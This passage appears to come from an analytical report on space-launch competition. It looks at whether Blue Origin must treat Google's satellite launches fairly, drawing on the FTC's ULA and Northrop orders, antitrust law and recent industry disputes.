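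Amazon's Leo is a more direct competitor to SpaceX. In 2025 SpaceX flew the three launches Amazon ordered in 2023, but the companies have also fought each other at the FCC. A regulatory filing can delay a competitor without breaking a launch contract, so Google should probably also watch what Blue Origin tells the FCC about Suncatcher.

SpaceX put AST SpaceMobile's first five commercial satellites into orbit in September 2024, even though AST competes with Starlink's own service for phones. AST also signed a contract for several New Glenn flights. In Blue Origin's announcement, AST's chief executive, Abel Avellan, gave the rocket's wide fairing as a reason, and New Glenn offers Google much the same advantage. Blue Origin lost AST's BlueBird 7 in April 2026 because of a faulty engine, which did more damage to AST than SpaceX's conflict of interest did.

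Blue Origin already supplies a rival. It sells BE-4 engines to ULA for the Vulcan rocket, which competes with New Glenn. The engines arrived years later than ULA had planned, and Vulcan's first flight slipped to January 2024. The delay alone doesn't suggest that Blue Origin was trying to hold back a rival, because New Glenn needed the same engine and flew a year after Vulcan. Blue Origin could have protected New Glenn by keeping the first good engines for itself.

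After May's explosion, Vulcan may need the same new valve parts as New Glenn. If the parts are scarce, Blue Origin would have to decide which rocket gets them first, which could be another test of how it treats a customer that is also a rival.

These cases are encouraging for Google, but they are biased toward success because companies that never got a launch, or got one on bad terms, attract less attention than those whose satellites flew. Suppliers also behave differently when they have spare rockets, as SpaceX did for much of this period.

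Other launch companies have complained about SpaceX. Jim Cantrell of Phantom Space said two potential customers couldn't sign with it because SpaceX's contracts discouraged them from using competitors. Tim Ellis of Relativity Space said SpaceX berated his investors and customers. Rocket Lab's Peter Beck accused SpaceX of selling shared flights below cost, initially at $5,000 per kilogram, to undercut small rockets like his, which cost about $21,500 per kilogram. SpaceX executive Gary Henry told The New York Times, "We make money on all our launches."

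None of the three executives said they had taken legal action, and outsiders can't check SpaceX's costs or contracts. Their complaints are about competition between rocket companies, whereas Google would worry about competition between satellite operators. The complaints matter to Google mainly because it will have fewer alternatives to Blue Origin if smaller launch companies fail.

### The order on United Launch Alliance

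The FTC has dealt before with a launch company whose customers competed with its owners. In 2005 Boeing and Lockheed Martin agreed to combine their rocket businesses in ULA. They were the only American companies offering medium and heavy launches to the government. Both also built satellites, so a competing satellite maker would have to rely on a rocket company that its rivals owned.

The FTC voted 5–0 in October 2006 to accept the merger with conditions. One commissioner, Pamela Jones Harbour, wrote that the agency would have had to challenge the merger if competition had been the only concern. The Defense Department wanted it for national security reasons.

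The FTC's *Decision and Order* (2007) barred ULA from favoring the satellite businesses of its owners, Boeing and Lockheed, on price, schedule, quality, data or staffing. ULA had to set up a separate team for each satellite maker that was preparing a bid, and the teams could not share confidential information. It could turn a satellite maker away only with government approval, and only if that company was incapable of doing the job or ULA was short of capacity. Boeing and Lockheed also had to consider other companies' rockets fairly.

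The order also created information barriers:

- ULA could use a satellite maker's confidential information only for providing launches. It could not pass the information to Boeing or Lockheed, apart from narrow exceptions such as board oversight.
- ULA had three months to move into premises separate from its owners' and two years to separate its computer networks. Its employees had to wear different badges.
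- An employee who had seen confidential information and then moved to Boeing or Lockheed had to stay off the programs concerned for at least a year.

A Defense Department compliance officer, with up to ten staff, could inspect documents and interview employees on three days' notice. The officer referred disputes to the secretary of the Air Force, who could decide the terms of a contract. The companies paid for most of this supervision.

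SpaceX and Northrop doubted that the order was strong enough. SpaceX, then a small newcomer, opposed the merger and proposed two structural remedies, which change the ownership or makeup of companies instead of regulating their behavior. The FTC (2007) replied to SpaceX on May 1, 2007, the day it issued the final order. According to the FTC (2007) letter sent to Northrop that day, Northrop, which built satellites, worried that the order would not fully protect its confidential information.

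The ULA order would have given Google little protection. Its duties applied only to US government programs, as the Department of Defense confirmed in a later notice, so ULA could have favored one private customer over another. The order also defined a program as the process up to the award of a contract, so it governed the terms ULA offered but did not directly control whose satellite flew first afterward. A similar order for Blue Origin would have to cover private customers and the launch schedule to address the delay Google should worry about most.

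### The order on Northrop Grumman and Orbital ATK

Eleven years later, Northrop was on the other side of a similar dispute. It was one of four companies able to build missile systems, and Orbital ATK was one of two American makers of the large solid-fuel motors those systems needed, according to the Los Angeles Times (2018). The other was Aerojet Rocketdyne. After Northrop's merger with Orbital ATK, Northrop's competitors might have to buy motors from it.

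The FTC (2018) was also worried about information passing in both directions. Missile makers share their designs with their motor supplier, so Orbital could pass rivals' designs to Northrop's missile business. Northrop's missile business would also learn about Aerojet's motors and could pass that information to Orbital.

The 20-year order requires Northrop to sell motors to its missile competitors on equal terms and keep the motor business behind a firewall. A Defense Department officer checks compliance. The FTC's *Analysis of Agreement Containing Consent Order to Aid Public Comment* (2018) describes the aim as keeping Northrop a "non-discriminatory merchant supplier", one that sells to all competitors without favoring its own business.

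Northrop and Boeing were competing to build a new intercontinental missile, and the order's firewall was supposed to let Northrop supply motors to Boeing, as *Acquisition of Orbital ATK Approved, Company Renamed Northrop Grumman Innovation Systems* explains. Boeing withdrew in July 2019, complaining that the motor business gave Northrop an unfair advantage. Northrop won the contract as the only bidder.

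The FTC began investigating Northrop's compliance that October. Almost three years later, Northrop's chief executive said the company was following the order, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Northrop CEO says company complying with FTC order mandating competition* (2022). Boeing's withdrawal shows that a promise of equal treatment may not persuade a company to rely on its rival, though Google was willing to rely on Blue Origin without any such order. The withdrawal doesn't prove that Northrop broke the rules, since Boeing had its own reasons to blame someone else.

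### Does Blue Origin have to treat Google equally?

Blue Origin does not appear to have any special legal duty to treat Google equally. The ULA order expired on May 1, 2017, and never applied to Blue Origin. The Northrop order covers only Northrop.

Both orders arose from mergers that companies needed to get past the FTC, which could demand promises in return. Blue Origin is developing its rocket and satellites itself, so the agency has had no merger to examine. The company could face a review if it bought a satellite or cloud company. The FCC is considering Sunrise, but it mainly looks at radio use, orbits and debris, and regulating how Blue Origin schedules other companies' launches would be unusual for it.

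General antitrust law still applies, but it would probably not help Google much. American courts usually let companies choose their customers, and the law against monopolization is aimed at companies that have a monopoly or are close to one. *SpaceX congressional scrutiny looms* (Novelly, 2026) reports that SpaceX accounted for nearly 94 percent of US orbital launches in 2025 and roughly 90 percent in 2026. Blue Origin launched once in 2026. Google could argue that few other rockets can carry its satellites, but it would have trouble showing that Blue Origin dominates the market.

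Contract and trade-secret law would protect Google more than antitrust law would. If Blue Origin misused confidential designs, Google could sue without showing that Blue Origin had a monopoly. Google would still have to prove what happened inside Blue Origin, so barriers that keep the information from the Sunrise team are better than a lawsuit afterward.

### Has anyone investigated competition in launch?

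No US agency appears to have announced a formal antitrust investigation of the launch market in 2025 or 2026. The FTC earlier looked into whether ULA had used an exclusive agreement to keep a Russian-designed engine from the rocket company Orbital Sciences, according to a Reuters report summarized by PYMNTS. That case was also about a supplier shutting out a competitor, but by denying it an engine.

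The closest recent case is Rocket Lab's $8 billion purchase of Iridium, which runs a satellite communications network. Like Blue Origin, Rocket Lab would own rockets and also satellites that compete with some of its customers. US antitrust authorities approved the deal on August 12, 2026, according to MLex's *Rocket Lab, Iridium receive US antitrust green light, await FCC approval*. The approval suggests that the authorities don't object in principle to one company owning both, although Rocket Lab launches far less than SpaceX.

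Rocket Lab's purchase of Iridium still needs the FCC's approval. Globalstar has asked the agency to examine Rocket Lab's conflict of interest as a supplier (SatNews, *Globalstar Petitions FCC to Scrutinize Rocket Lab Supplier Conflict*, 2026). SpaceX, Globalstar and Ligado also accuse Iridium of using frivolous filings to delay competitors (Neenan, *Other Satellite Companies Not Excited About Rocket Lab-Iridium Deal*, 2026). Rocket Lab and Iridium answer that these concerns have nothing to do with the purchase. SpaceX doesn't oppose the deal (Fortes, *SpaceX urges FCC to examine Iridium conduct*, 2026).

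An FCC condition on equal treatment of customers would set an important precedent for Blue Origin, because it could show that a satellite regulator was willing to intervene where antitrust authorities had not.

Congress may investigate SpaceX in 2027, as Democrats won a majority in November's elections and have promised inquiries into Musk's businesses. Aides and former officials told Novelly that these could cover how the military came to depend so heavily on one company. But they seem likely to focus on Musk's political influence, government contracts and Starlink's role in Ukraine. An inquiry into whether SpaceX treats competing satellite companies fairly would be more useful to Google.

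Other antitrust disputes around SpaceX have even less to do with launch. Warren and Casar, two Democratic members of Congress, asked regulators to scrutinize SpaceX's $17 billion purchase of radio spectrum from EchoStar. In October 2026 Musk suggested merging SpaceX with Tesla. A former Justice Department official saw real antitrust risks in that merger, but said regulators tend to think mergers between a supplier and its customer help competition by making supply chains more efficient (Gold, 2026, *SpaceX-Tesla merger could face antitrust scrutiny*).

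### The case for selling to rivals

Google's purchase may help competition more than Blue Origin's conflict of interest harms it. SpaceX makes about nine in ten US orbital launches, and a second company that can regularly carry large satellites would give every customer another choice. If satellite companies refused to buy launches from potential rivals, many would have to rule out both SpaceX and Blue Origin, and Blue Origin would get less of the experience it needs to make New Glenn reliable.

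Launch prices suggest that more competition would help customers. SpaceX raised the list price of a Falcon 9 launch from around $54 million in 2013 to roughly $74 million, even though it learned to reuse the booster during that time. Most of that 37 percent increase is probably general inflation, so customers haven't paid much more in real terms. But SpaceX also hasn't passed on much of the saving from reuse in its list price, as one would expect of the cheapest supplier when it has few serious competitors.

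Google's money alone makes little difference to Blue Origin, given Amazon's 120 launches and Blue Origin's recent funding round. But a successful flight for Google would be evidence that New Glenn can deliver large computing satellites, and it could attract other companies planning them. Another failure would leave customers even more dependent on SpaceX.

Owning satellites can also make a launch company more efficient. Iridium's chief executive, Matt Desch, told Reuters he didn't think Starlink would exist if it had needed to pay another company $10 billion to $20 billion for launches. Sunrise could give Blue Origin a reason to build more rockets and pads. Spreading their cost over more flights might make each flight cheaper. Outside customers would benefit if Blue Origin had flights left over for them.

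Some suppliers have a stronger reason than Blue Origin to help their competitors launch. Rocket Lab sells solar panels and other parts to satellite makers, and Beck told Reuters that the company is "very self-interested to make sure that everybody else launches", because its parts business would suffer if they couldn't. Blue Origin earns money from Google only when it launches Google's satellites. It would have more to lose by delaying those launches if Google placed a larger order and paid part of the price after each launch.
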